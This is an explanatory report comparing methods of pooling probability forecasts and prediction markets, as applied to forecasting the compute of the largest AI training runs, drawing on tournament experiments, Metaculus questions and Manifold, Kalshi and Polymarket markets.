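*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) offers two explanations for why moving a pooled forecast away from 50% can improve it. The first is that the probability scale is bounded. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an individual's error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by dozens, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this bias if errors in each direction are equally common. The second explanation applies to the median too. People who know they are missing information sensibly shade their forecasts towards 50%. If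 different people are missing different information, the group knows more than any member does, so its forecast should be more confident.

They tested this on the tournament's first year, using 80 questions with two possible answers, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise, then found the power that gave the best average Brier score.

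| Forecasters | Formula | Best power | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The results fit the explanation. The median needs less correction than the mean, and experts' forecasts need less than other people's because experts believe they are missing less information. The median scored better than the mean before the correction and worse after it. The least expert group had the best corrected score of all, presumably because its members had more varied information.

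The improvements are large but somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the powers using the same questions on which they report the scores, although leaving out one question at a time changed the powers very little. They also dropped a question they thought misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes forecasts worse on such questions, and the forecasts of training compute in 2022 would have produced several.

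*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested two simpler formulas, the mean and the median. It took thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments and pooled either all thirty or only the ten or twenty that looked best on various indicators of quality. The median was generally more accurate. Selecting the better forecasts improved the mean more often than the median, perhaps because the median already limits the effect of bad forecasts.

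One of those indicators, a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Past accuracy can still be useful over hundreds of questions, where small advantages add up, but it is little help to a pool that has to forecast one training run.

### Accuracy weights in a football contest

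Sports offer far more questions than politics does. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2006) used an online contest in which people gave probabilities for American professional football games. The contest covered 1,319 games over five seasons and grew from 625 to 2,231 participants.

The contest scored each forecast as 100 − 400(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability that the team would win and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, so answering 50% every time scored zero. The median participant scored below that every season. But the mean forecast of only the participants who finished below zero scored between 1,763 and 2,717 points a season, enough to place in the top 80 each year.

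Dani and colleagues then tried to beat the plain mean. Their "experts algorithm" starts everyone with equal weight and, after each game, cuts each person's weight in proportion to their error. Another method, which they call Variance, assumes that each person's forecasts scatter around the true probability by some typical amount σ, and weights that person by 1/σ². It estimates σ from the person's distance from the pooled forecast, without using the results of the games, then recalculates the pool with the new weights and repeats.

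| Method | Points over five seasons | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Each season's top participant, known only afterwards | 17,934 | 0.216 |
| Variance | 15,220 | 0.221 |
| Experts algorithm, best version | 14,812 | 0.222 |
| Mean of the 30 leaders so far | 14,699 | 0.222 |
| Plain mean | 14,366 | 0.223 |

The variance method beat the mean in 9 of 11 experiments, including some on college basketball, and was the most consistent method tested. But the total improvement in Brier score over more than a thousand games was less than 0.002. The experts algorithm lost to the mean in two of the five seasons. Following the season's leaders did worse than the mean in 2002 and 2004, because bold forecasters who had been lucky early on gained weight just before their luck ended.

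Football is a hard test for weighted pools because the participants all know much the same about the teams. Compute forecasters also know much the same things, but perhaps only one or two of their questions resolve each year, which leaves little data for estimating weights. Weights can also be based on more than past scores. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes an earlier project that trained a statistical model to predict outcomes from several features of the forecasts and used the model's probabilities as weights. That pool was more accurate than one that weighted people by their confidence alone.

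### Tests on Metaculus questions

In 2021, Jaime Sevilla, a founder of Epoch AI, compared the formulas on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. He applied each formula twice, once weighting all forecasts equally and once giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does.

| Formula | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
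| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Same, with a power of about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Weighting forecasts by recency improved the mean's score by 0.016, more than switching from the mean to the extremized geometric pool did, so out-of-date forecasts seem to be a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Discarding old forecasts probably helps at least as much for a fast-moving quantity like the size of the largest training run.

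The best result, 0.106, came from extremizing away from 36%, the share of these questions that had resolved "yes". Nobody could have known that share in advance, though it had been fairly stable over time. Sevilla also picked the power of 1.5 after seeing the results. When another forecaster tried a power of 2.5 on 847 Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved only from 0.116 to 0.115, and the logarithmic score worsened from −0.370 to −0.386 because the stronger correction increased the penalty for confident mistakes.

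That forecaster suspected that extremizing had helped mainly because Metaculus users were too cautious before 2020. If so, the best extremizing power changes as forecasters learn, and a value fitted to old questions will push forecasts on new ones too close to 0 or 1.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles of FLOP

All these contests used yes-or-no questions. When the forecast is of an amount, organisers can average the probabilities forecasters give to each range of outcomes, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. They can also average quantiles, here on a logarithmic scale, by averaging everyone's 5% values, then everyone's 10% values, and so on.

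Suppose two forecasters give medians of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP for the largest run, and each forecast is normal on a log scale with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two peaks, near 10^26 and 10^27 | One narrow peak at 3.2×10^26 |
| Median | 3.2×10^26 | 3.2×10^26 |
| 90% range | 4×10^25 to 2.4×10^27 | 1.0×10^26 to 9.9×10^26 |
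| Chance of a result within a factor of 1.4 of the median | 11% | 38% |
| Chance of more than 10^27 | 25% | 5% |

The two formulas give the same point forecast, but their probabilities of passing 10^27 differ by a factor of five. Averaging quantiles gives the most weight to a middle outcome that both forecasters consider unlikely. That is reasonable if each forecaster has made a noisy estimate of the same thing, since their errors should partly cancel. It is a mistake if they disagree about whether a new data centre will open in time, because the run will then be large or small and probably not in between.

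For compute, averaging probabilities looks safer than averaging quantiles or using the similar method from the 2022 expert tournament. Large disagreements tend to be about whether something will happen at all, and the narrower ranges that the other two methods produce have a poor record.

The geometric approach also extends to forecasts of amounts. In this example, taking the geometric mean of the two probability curves gives the same single peak as averaging quantiles. But when organisers divide the answer into ranges, the pooled probability that a run will pass 10^27 FLOP can depend on how many ranges the question has above and below that threshold. One of Neyman's examples shows the same problem with weather forecasts. One forecaster gives sunny, cloudy and rainy weather probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric pool puts sunshine at 75%. If the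 forecasters had been asked only whether it would be sunny, and had given the same 60% and 75%, the pool would have been 68%. The arithmetic mean is 67.5% both times.

Extremizing also works on amounts if there is a starting estimate to move away from. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a rule that would work however the experts' evidence overlapped, as long as each additional expert added less than the one before. They scored each rule by the share of the possible improvement over the starting estimate that it guarantees. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the figures are 14%, 25% and 31%. Extremizing multiplies the average's distance from the starting estimate, and the best multiple approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the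 number of experts grows. With many experts, if the starting estimate is 100 and the average is 110, the pooled forecast should be about 117.

### When the whole group is too low

Groups have mostly underestimated compute, and few of these formulas were designed to handle that. If five forecasts were 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8×10^25 FLOP and the record turned out to be 5×10^26, the median and the geometric mean would both be too low by 1.2 orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean, 4×10^25, would be too low by 1.1. It is never below the geometric mean, so it will look better whenever a group is too low and worse whenever a group is too high. No weighted average could reduce the error below 0.8 orders of magnitude, because it cannot exceed the highest forecast.

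Weighting forecasters can easily make a pooled forecast less accurate. The Variance method did well on football by giving more weight to people who stayed close to the consensus. But in a group that shares an error, the person furthest from the consensus may be the only one who is right, and the method would give that person the least weight. In a pool of the 2022 superforecasters, for example, it would have given very little weight to Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar training run.

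When forecasters are all on the wrong side of 50%, extremizing makes the pooled forecast worse. Suppose five people had put the chance of a 10^26 FLOP training run by the end of 2025 at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40%. The mean is 23%, the median is 20%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 21%. Raising those pooled odds to the power of 1.5 lowers the probability from 21% to 12%. Since Grok 4 passed the threshold, the Brier score would have been 0.59 for the mean and 0.77 for the extremized pool.

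Extremizing away from a trend fails in the same way. The Metaculus Pros' median for the end of 2025 was 2.9×10^25 FLOP, while a six-month doubling time gave 3.5×10^26. With the trend as the starting estimate, Neyman and Roughgarden's rule would have moved the forecast even further below it, because the rule treats the experts' distance from the starting estimate as evidence. Multiplying that distance by √3 on a log scale gives 4.7×10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of what GPT-4 had already used, and increases the error from 1.2 to 2.0 orders of magnitude.

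Averaging probabilities reduces the harm from the error but doesn't correct it. If the record in the two-person example turned out to be 3.2×10^27 FLOP, above both forecasters' medians, the averaged probabilities would have given a result at least that large a 2.4% chance, compared with 0.04% for the averaged quantiles. Both pools would have been badly wrong, but a planner using the averaged probabilities would have had some warning.

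The direct remedy for forecasts that are consistently too high or too low is to shift the whole forecast. Baron and colleagues mention formulas with a second parameter that raises or lowers every probability, alongside the one that makes them more extreme. For forecasts of FLOP, the equivalent is to add a constant, based on how far earlier forecasts fell short, to the logarithm of the pooled forecast.

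It is hard to know whether a forecast's past error will persist. The public pool in the Our World in Data tournament was 0.6 orders of magnitude too low for 2023. Applying that correction to the Metaculus forecast of training costs for 2024 would have raised it from $368 million to about $1.5 billion. The original forecast was already too high, so the correction would have increased the error to between 0.8 and 1.1 orders of magnitude.

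## Prediction markets on the size of training runs

Prediction markets could have helped with two problems in the forecasts of 2022. A market price can move within minutes of an announcement, whereas a panel's median changes only when its members return to update their forecasts. Markets also let someone who knows more than the public about a training run earn money by trading on that knowledge. So far, most markets on compute have been too small to provide either benefit.

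### How a price forms

The two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, use order books, which are lists of outstanding offers. Suppose one trader offers to buy a "yes" contract on a 10^27 FLOP run for up to 58 cents, and another offers to sell one for at least 62. Nothing happens until somebody accepts one of these offers or makes a better one. Readers usually take the midpoint, 60 cents, as a probability of 60%. Someone who thinks the run won't happen can buy a "no" contract for 42 cents instead of selling a "yes" contract short.

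The gap between the best offers to buy and sell is a rough guide to how much a price can be trusted. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) gives two examples from Intrade, an early prediction market. In January 2012 the offers put Barack Obama's chance of re-election between 53.3% and 53.9%. The offers on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney gave almost no forecast, because they ranged from 15.1% to 99.0%.

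The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule for thin markets like the second one. A program called an automated market maker always quotes a price and accepts any trade. In the logarithmic version, the cost function is

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold, and b is a liquidity parameter set by whoever funds the market. A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of a "yes" share is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

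Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. C is then 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 50%. If someone buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 97.4, so the trade costs about 28 and moves the price to about 62%. The buyer makes about 22 if the event happens and loses about 28 if it doesn't. In each case, the amount equals 100 times the new price's logarithmic score minus the old price's. The market therefore works like a series of scored forecasts in which each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast.

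A trader who can afford it does best by buying until the price equals their own probability. Moving the price from 50% to 90% requires risking 161, so a trader who thinks the probability is 90% but has only 28 to spend has to stop at 62%.

If the price starts at 50%, the funder can lose at most b ln 2, which is 69 in this example. Traders as a group can earn no more than this for their information. To pay someone $10,000 for moving a price from 50% to near certainty, the funder would have to set b at about 14,400.

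Manifold, the platform with the most markets on training compute, uses another formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes it. The market maker holds reserves of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps their product constant. Suppose it starts with 100 of each and a trader spends 25 on "yes". The market maker adds 25 shares of each kind to its reserves, then gives the trader 45 "yes" shares to bring the product back to 10,000. This leaves 80 "yes" and 125 "no" shares. The price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total number of shares in the reserves, 125/205, or 61%.

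### Manifold's markets on training compute

Anyone can create a market on Manifold, where users mostly bet play money called mana (Ṁ). Five people traded on *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*, a market about the best model with freely downloadable weights as of 1 July 2025.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Price in December 2024 | Price in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^24 | 6% | 4% |
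| 3×10^24 to 10^25 | 7% | 12% |
| 10^25 to 3×10^25 | 8% | 15% |
| 3×10^25 to 10^26 | 38% | 33% |
| 3×10^26 to 10^27 | 30% | 25% |
| Above 10^27 | 11% | 10% |

The market had no option for 10^26 to 3×10^26 FLOP, so anyone who expected a result in that range had nothing to buy. The listed prices add up to about 100% without it.

The best such model in July 2025 was probably DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made it by further training V3, whose training had taken about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so the answer falls in a range that traders had priced at 12%. The April prices imply a median of about 6×10^25 FLOP, which is too high by 1.3 orders of magnitude. R1 had been public since January and anyone could have updated the price, but hardly anyone did. The total amount traded rose only from Ṁ1,179 in December to Ṁ1,237 in April.

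Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* attracted 17 traders. Before the model's release, they put a 60% chance on more than 4.5×10^26 FLOP, and their prices imply a median of about 6.6×10^26. Grok 4, at 5×10^26, was still the largest run in Epoch's data a year after GPT-5 came out, so the market's median was probably too high. One trader had reasoned that Grok 3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP and that frontier compute doubles every five months, which pointed to about 10^27 for GPT-5. This argument didn't account for the fact that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training than from a bigger initial run and couldn't yet scale post-training up to GPT-4.5's level of compute.

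Metaculus had run a similar question about the previous generation, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022). The 43 forecasters' median was 1.3×10^25 FLOP, 0.2 orders of magnitude below the result of 2.1×10^25. One question on each platform can't show which method is better, especially as GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, broke the pattern of its predecessors.

The GPT-5 market also shows how much a market depends on how its creator writes the options. The original ranges overlapped, so a result of 2×10^26 would have fitted two of them. The creator then changed the ranges, and one trader sold their position because the options were no longer the ones they had bought.

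Other Manifold markets ask yes-or-no questions. The table scores four of them against public estimates of compute.

| Question | Date of price | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run above 10^26 FLOP in China before 2025 | December 2024 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| A run above 10^26 FLOP in China before 2026 | 2025 | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Any model above 10^28 FLOP before 2026 | April 2025 | 9% | No | 0.01 |
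| Largest run at the end of 2025 is in the United States | 2025 | 87% | Yes | 0.02 |

The three good scores were easy to get. The first price was high for an event with at most a month left to happen, and the event in the third question would have required a run 20 times larger than Grok 4. The 2026 question about China was a harder test, and its price scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In spring 2026, one trader in Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* still put the largest known run in the country at about 3×10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold.

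Prices on related questions were also inconsistent. In 2025, Manifold showed an 82% chance of a Chinese run above 10^25 FLOP before 2027 and an 85% chance of one above 10^26, although any run that passes the second threshold also passes the first. A trader could have bought "yes" on the lower threshold for 82 and "no" on the higher one for 15, paying 97 for a pair that would return at least 100 whatever happened. Traders would normally take that profit and so correct the prices, but here it was only 3% on a tiny stake, payable up to two years later.

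The market on a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP before 2027 had fallen to 71% by April 2026 and stood at 73% in May, with 13 traders, some of them bots. One bot spent Ṁ25 on "yes" and moved the price from 65% to 70%. Its reasoning, which Manifold displays beside the trade, was that DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series, at 1.5×10^25, had both reached 15–30% of the threshold. In fact, V3 reached only 3%. Another bot had earlier made a better argument for "no" but spent only Ṁ15. It argued that Chinese companies increasingly train in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run would not count, and that the press seldom reports FLOP figures.

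The market and poll questions that match most closely are about a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Manifold's traders gave China a 44% chance of one before 2028, and RAND's forecasters later gave all non-American developers a 55% chance by June 2027. The dates and categories differ too much to say which group was more accurate, but both figures look far too high. Panels and polls had underestimated frontier runs in 2022. By 2025, Manifold's traders were overestimating runs behind the frontier, perhaps because they applied the frontier's growth rate to companies with far fewer chips.

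### Contracts on the price of renting chips

The real-money platforms cover compute mainly through its price. Their busiest AI contracts are about which company has the best model, not about compute. But this year both platforms began letting traders bet on the hourly rental price of Nvidia chips. *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes a contract that cost 30 cents on 6 August and pays $1 if the H200 chip averages more than $5 an hour during August. Most of these contracts settle on an index from Ornn, a company that tracks rental prices.

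Kalshi also combines the prices of its weekly and monthly contracts into a curve of expected rental prices, which Markets Media describes as a reference for companies negotiating private deals. The curve is closer to what a planner needs than a single yes-or-no price, if the underlying contracts are accurate.

Prediction markets on GPU rental prices haven't been very accurate so far. In *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*, an analysis for the data firm Allium, Denk and Shehdula (2026) found that two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its implied price was typically about 10% away from the final one. That is only 0.04 orders of magnitude, much less than the errors in forecasts of training runs, but it's a large error for a public index with two days to go.

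Longer forecasts have done worse in at least one case. Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, reports that in mid-August, when the H200 rented for $4.99, Polymarket's traders saw a 60% chance that the rental price would end the year below $5. By early December, according to Macro Markets, Polymarket's prices implied a 99% chance that the December average would be above $5 and a 67% chance that it would be above $6. The traders had favored the wrong outcome in August, though a 60% forecast should fail about 40% of the time.

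Even an accurate rental price would help little in predicting the size of the largest run. Armani finds that the H100 price implied by Kalshi's contracts rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in August. At the August price, a developer with a fixed budget could rent 38% fewer chip-hours, shrinking its run by 0.2 orders of magnitude. But rental prices also rise when developers want more compute, so a high price may come before a larger run. The biggest companies also train mostly on chips that they own or lease for years.

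Contracts on chipmakers' revenue would be another indirect guide. Armani counts $124,000 of trading in contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and margins and on Broadcom's AI revenue, compared with $230 million in contracts on what companies are worth.

### Few traders and small rewards

Trading in markets on chip rental prices had reached $4.4 million on Kalshi and $285,000 on Polymarket by late July 2026, according to Roberts. These totals count each contract at its full $1 payout, so traders put up less than that. In August, Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the month's most popular compute market at slightly over $100,000. In markets this small, a single trade can account for much of the total. Polymarket (2026) announced a six-figure trade in June between two firms, one of which was hedging the cost of H100s. If Polymarket's $285,000 includes that trade, it made up more than a third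 of the total.

Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of whether heavier trading makes prices more accurate. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the answer. He used AI tools to select 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from 2024 to March 2026, and checked their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. He found no significant relationship among shorter markets.

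Low volume is a bad sign for most questions about training runs, because they stay open for longer than 90 days. The extreme case is Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^30 FLOP in China*, which had one trader, so its price of 34% was one person's opinion.

Manifold uses play money, but its users compete for places on leaderboards and have been able to donate winnings to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi find its prices about as accurate as those of traditional platforms, though their result covers the whole site, including many markets far busier than the ones on compute. Real money seems to attract more traders. Struct, which tracks trading, counted 197 traders in a contract on whether an index of H100 rents would fall to $2.10 by the end of April 2026, more than ten times as many as in the GPT-5 market.

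A larger subsidy might fix this. A market can pay for research that nobody does for a poll, such as working out from building permits when a data centre will open, but Ṁ25 is too small a reward for the hours it takes.

### Money tied up until a distant deadline

Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract that pays $1 in two years is worth 92.5 cents to them today, and one that pays in ten years is worth only 68 cents. If optimists will pay 32 cents for the ten-year "yes" contract, the "no" contract costs 68 cents, so the trader has no reason to buy it even if they are right.

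The prices of contracts that settle far in the future drift towards 50%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises the theory behind this, which the economist Werner Antweiler worked out in 2012. If a contract is worth 20 cents, buying it for 18 returns 11%, while selling it for 22 means putting up 78 cents for something worth 80, a return of under 3%. Buyers at low prices therefore find it easier than sellers to beat what they could earn elsewhere, and their demand pushes the price up. Near 100%, sellers have the advantage and push the price down.

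A study of 1,787 Intrade markets found this pattern, with prices for distant events off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. But traders in real markets also have less information about distant events, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from tied-up money.

Maresca used a simulation to separate the two. He had AI language models trade contracts whose true probability he knew. The contracts resolved in either four days or two years, and positions either earned interest or did not, which made four conditions. He told half the traders to tolerate high risk and half to tolerate medium risk, and gave them all the same information whatever the deadline.

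Moving the deadline from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, whereas Antweiler's theory predicted about 6. The longer deadline had a much larger effect on participation. Traders put 75% of their wealth into the short market and 17% into the long one. Paying interest raised the long market's share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for anyone to measure the effect on contracts lasting several years. The interest is also less attractive than a savings account's because it depends on the position's current value. Someone who puts in $500 and sees the price halve earns interest on $250.

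AI traders may be more rational than people, so the true bias could be larger than 0.72 points. Even the Intrade figures are too small to explain a price of 57% for a Chinese run that was far from happening. In compute markets, the drop in participation is probably more damaging than the bias, because these markets already have so few traders.

Some compute markets have no final date. Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* concerns the first model to reach a risk level defined by Anthropic. The creator decided in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 qualified, but the market stays open until someone publishes a credible FLOP figure for it. Anthropic has not usually published such figures. For the earlier Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI has only an estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which it labels speculative. The market could therefore stay open indefinitely, and its six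 traders might never collect even if they are right about the model's compute.

### Manipulation of thin markets

Someone who wants regulators or investors to expect a larger training run could buy "yes" to raise the market price. Many economists thought that other traders would quickly reverse the effect of such a trade. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

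Traders pushed prices back fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It probably lasted because people treat a price as evidence. When they see 55% instead of 50%, some assume that another trader has relevant information. A follow-up on markets where winnings could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Markets with more traders, more volume or a matching question on another platform were harder to manipulate. Markets on training compute usually have few traders and little volume. A Metaculus or RAND question on the same run would help by giving traders an outside estimate to compare with the price.

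Under Hanson's formula, a small price manipulation can last because correcting it earns little. With b at 100 and a true probability of 50%, pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs 10.5 for shares worth 10 on average, so the manipulator can expect to lose only 0.5. Whoever pushes the price back can expect to gain the same 0.5, which is hardly worth the effort of finding out that the price is wrong. Both the loss and the gain grow in proportion to b.

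The experiment used small shocks that left prices looking plausible, and the effects of larger shocks might not last. But a 5-point error is small compared with the other errors in these markets. A bot's careless trades moved the price in a market on a Chinese training run by as much, though no one was trying to mislead anyone.

### Employees who know the answer

The people who know most about a training run work for the company doing it. If OpenAI's staff had been free to bet in late 2022, prices in a market on the largest run would probably have reflected GPT-4's compute, which the forecasters in the Metaculus pools had no way of knowing.

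The law mostly prevents employees from betting on confidential knowledge of training runs. In the United States, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. An engineer who bought "yes" contracts because of an internal schedule would normally be breaking both the rule and their employment contract. The rule generally lets a company trade on its own plans, as a farmer can sell a crop in advance, but an exchange may set stricter terms, and a large bet would reveal to competitors what the company was doing.

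Insiders make prices more accurate, but other traders leave if they expect to lose to people who already know the result, and the insiders then have nobody to win money from. Compute markets also have a second group of insiders, Epoch's staff. Many of these markets resolve on Epoch's estimates, which its staff know before publication, even when they know no more than anyone else about the run itself.

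## Experiments that compare markets with polls

Existing forecasts of training runs can't show whether markets work better than polls, because each platform asked different people different questions. In a fairer test, researchers recruit one pool of people, randomly assign each person to trade or to state probabilities, and give everyone the same questions. The largest experiments of this kind used geopolitical questions.

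### The Good Judgment Project experiment

The Good Judgment Project, a research team based at the University of Pennsylvania, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Over two seasons of that tournament, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to prediction polls and collected their forecasts of 261 events (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017).

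*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a market that used an order book. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money, and contracts paid $100 if the event happened. The last price before midnight counted as the day's forecast, and a leaderboard ranked traders by wealth. Poll forecasters stated probabilities, alone or in teams. Team members could share evidence, but each gave their own forecast. A leaderboard ranked poll forecasters by Brier score. Participants received gift certificates for taking part, whatever their accuracy. The project's superforecasters worked separately.

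Whether markets beat polls depended on how the researchers pooled the poll forecasts. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain mean of those forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, told Penn Today in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that in theory markets should "always win".

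Among ordinary forecasters in the tournament's final season, the plain mean of the team polls had a Brier score of 0.228, the market 0.215 and the fully adjusted pool 0.203. These scores use the doubled Brier scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.5. The order is the same as in the 2017 experiment, but the gap between the market and the adjusted pool could be due to chance.

Team polls had their biggest lead over the market early in questions that stayed open for several months. The polls were clearly more accurate months before resolution, but the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks. Half of the tournament's questions lasted between 40 and 153 days.

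The markets and polls in the experiment differed in more than trading and averaging. The teams could discuss questions and correct each other's mistakes, while traders worked alone and learned from others only through prices and orders. Some of the polls' advantage may therefore come from teamwork.

### Traders who also stated their beliefs

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, collected market and poll forecasts from the same people. The 535 traders in one of the project's markets had to enter the probability they gave to an event before each order went through. The data cover 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Kenneth Bae, an American, would leave North Korea by May 2014, and include about 37,000 orders that led to trades.

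Traders seem to have taken the extra question seriously, although nobody paid them for honest answers. If their stated probabilities were right, only 16% of their orders would have lost money on average, and some of those orders came from traders cashing in a successful bet. Dana and colleagues then pooled the stated probabilities, adding one adjustment at a time, with settings fitted to an earlier season.

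| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Same, extremized with a power of 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the final pool | 0.210 |

The difference between the final pool and the price was modest, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% each time instead of 66.3%, and it was not statistically significant. Averaging the price with the pool was significantly better than using the price alone and improved the score on 85% of the questions, so the traders evidently had information that their trades had not added to the price.

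Timing mattered here too. In the first half of a question's life, the pool scored 0.232 and the price 0.271. In the second half, the price was slightly ahead, with 0.185 to the pool's 0.191. Dana and colleagues estimate that when the best offers to buy and sell were almost equal, the price had an advantage of 0.042 just before resolution, which shrank by 0.014 for each month remaining. The pool and the price would therefore be equally accurate about three months before resolution, or about seven weeks before if the offers were ten percentage points apart.

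Early prices were almost as well calibrated as the pool, meaning that events priced at a given probability happened about as often as that probability implied. Most of the pool's early advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Having money tied up until a distant deadline therefore doesn't explain the advantage, because it would have had to push early prices systematically away from the correct probabilities. Unfilled orders don't explain it either, because adding the beliefs attached to them did not make the pool more accurate.

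An organiser could get much of the benefit with less polling. When Dana and colleagues used stated beliefs only in the first 30 days of each question and relied on the market price afterwards, they got about half of the full improvement, with a score of 0.218.

The traders had seen the latest price and the order book before they stated their beliefs, so the pooled beliefs included information already in the market. The result is good evidence for asking traders what they think, but weaker evidence that a poll without a market would have done as well.

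### Better forecasters and better markets

In the tournament's final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared markets with team polls on 136 questions. They used both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the market | 404 | 122 |
| Number in the polls | 430 | 139 |
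| Brier score of the market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Brier score of the polls, plain mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Brier score of the polls, fully adjusted | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045, while switching from a market to a poll improved it by only 0.015, which was not significant. The plain mean of just two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, averaged 0.176, much better than the combined forecast of 430 ordinary forecasters with every adjustment applied.

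Much of the difference between the superforecasters' market and their polls arose because the market's prices were too close to 50%. Raising the market's odds to a power of 1.32, the value that had worked best in the previous season, improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161. This adjustment, called extremizing, hadn't helped the prices Dana and colleagues studied, so organisers can't assume that every market would benefit from it.

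The researchers assigned almost all the ordinary forecasters at random, but many superforecasters chose their own system. Of the 107 who returned from the previous season, 85 stayed in the polls. Superforecasters also attended workshops, so training and motivation may have contributed to the improvement, along with skill.

The near-tie between markets and polls seems to conflict with the 2017 experiment, in which team polls beat the market. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the change to the type of market. The 2017 market used an order book, while the later one used an automated market maker based on Hanson's logarithmic formula. They had run both types for one season, with traders assigned at random. On 147 questions, the market maker scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245, a significant difference. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question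 opened.

This result is the most useful one for designing a market on compute. Even the typical question in that test had 70 to 80 traders, far more than Manifold's markets on training runs have. An order book would therefore be a poor choice for questions about training runs.

Polls were also better at identifying skilled forecasters. The correlation between ordinary forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, probably because one large bet can determine a trader's ranking for the whole season. The very best traders were an exception, since those who qualified as superforecasters through a market later did as well in polls as people who had qualified through polls.

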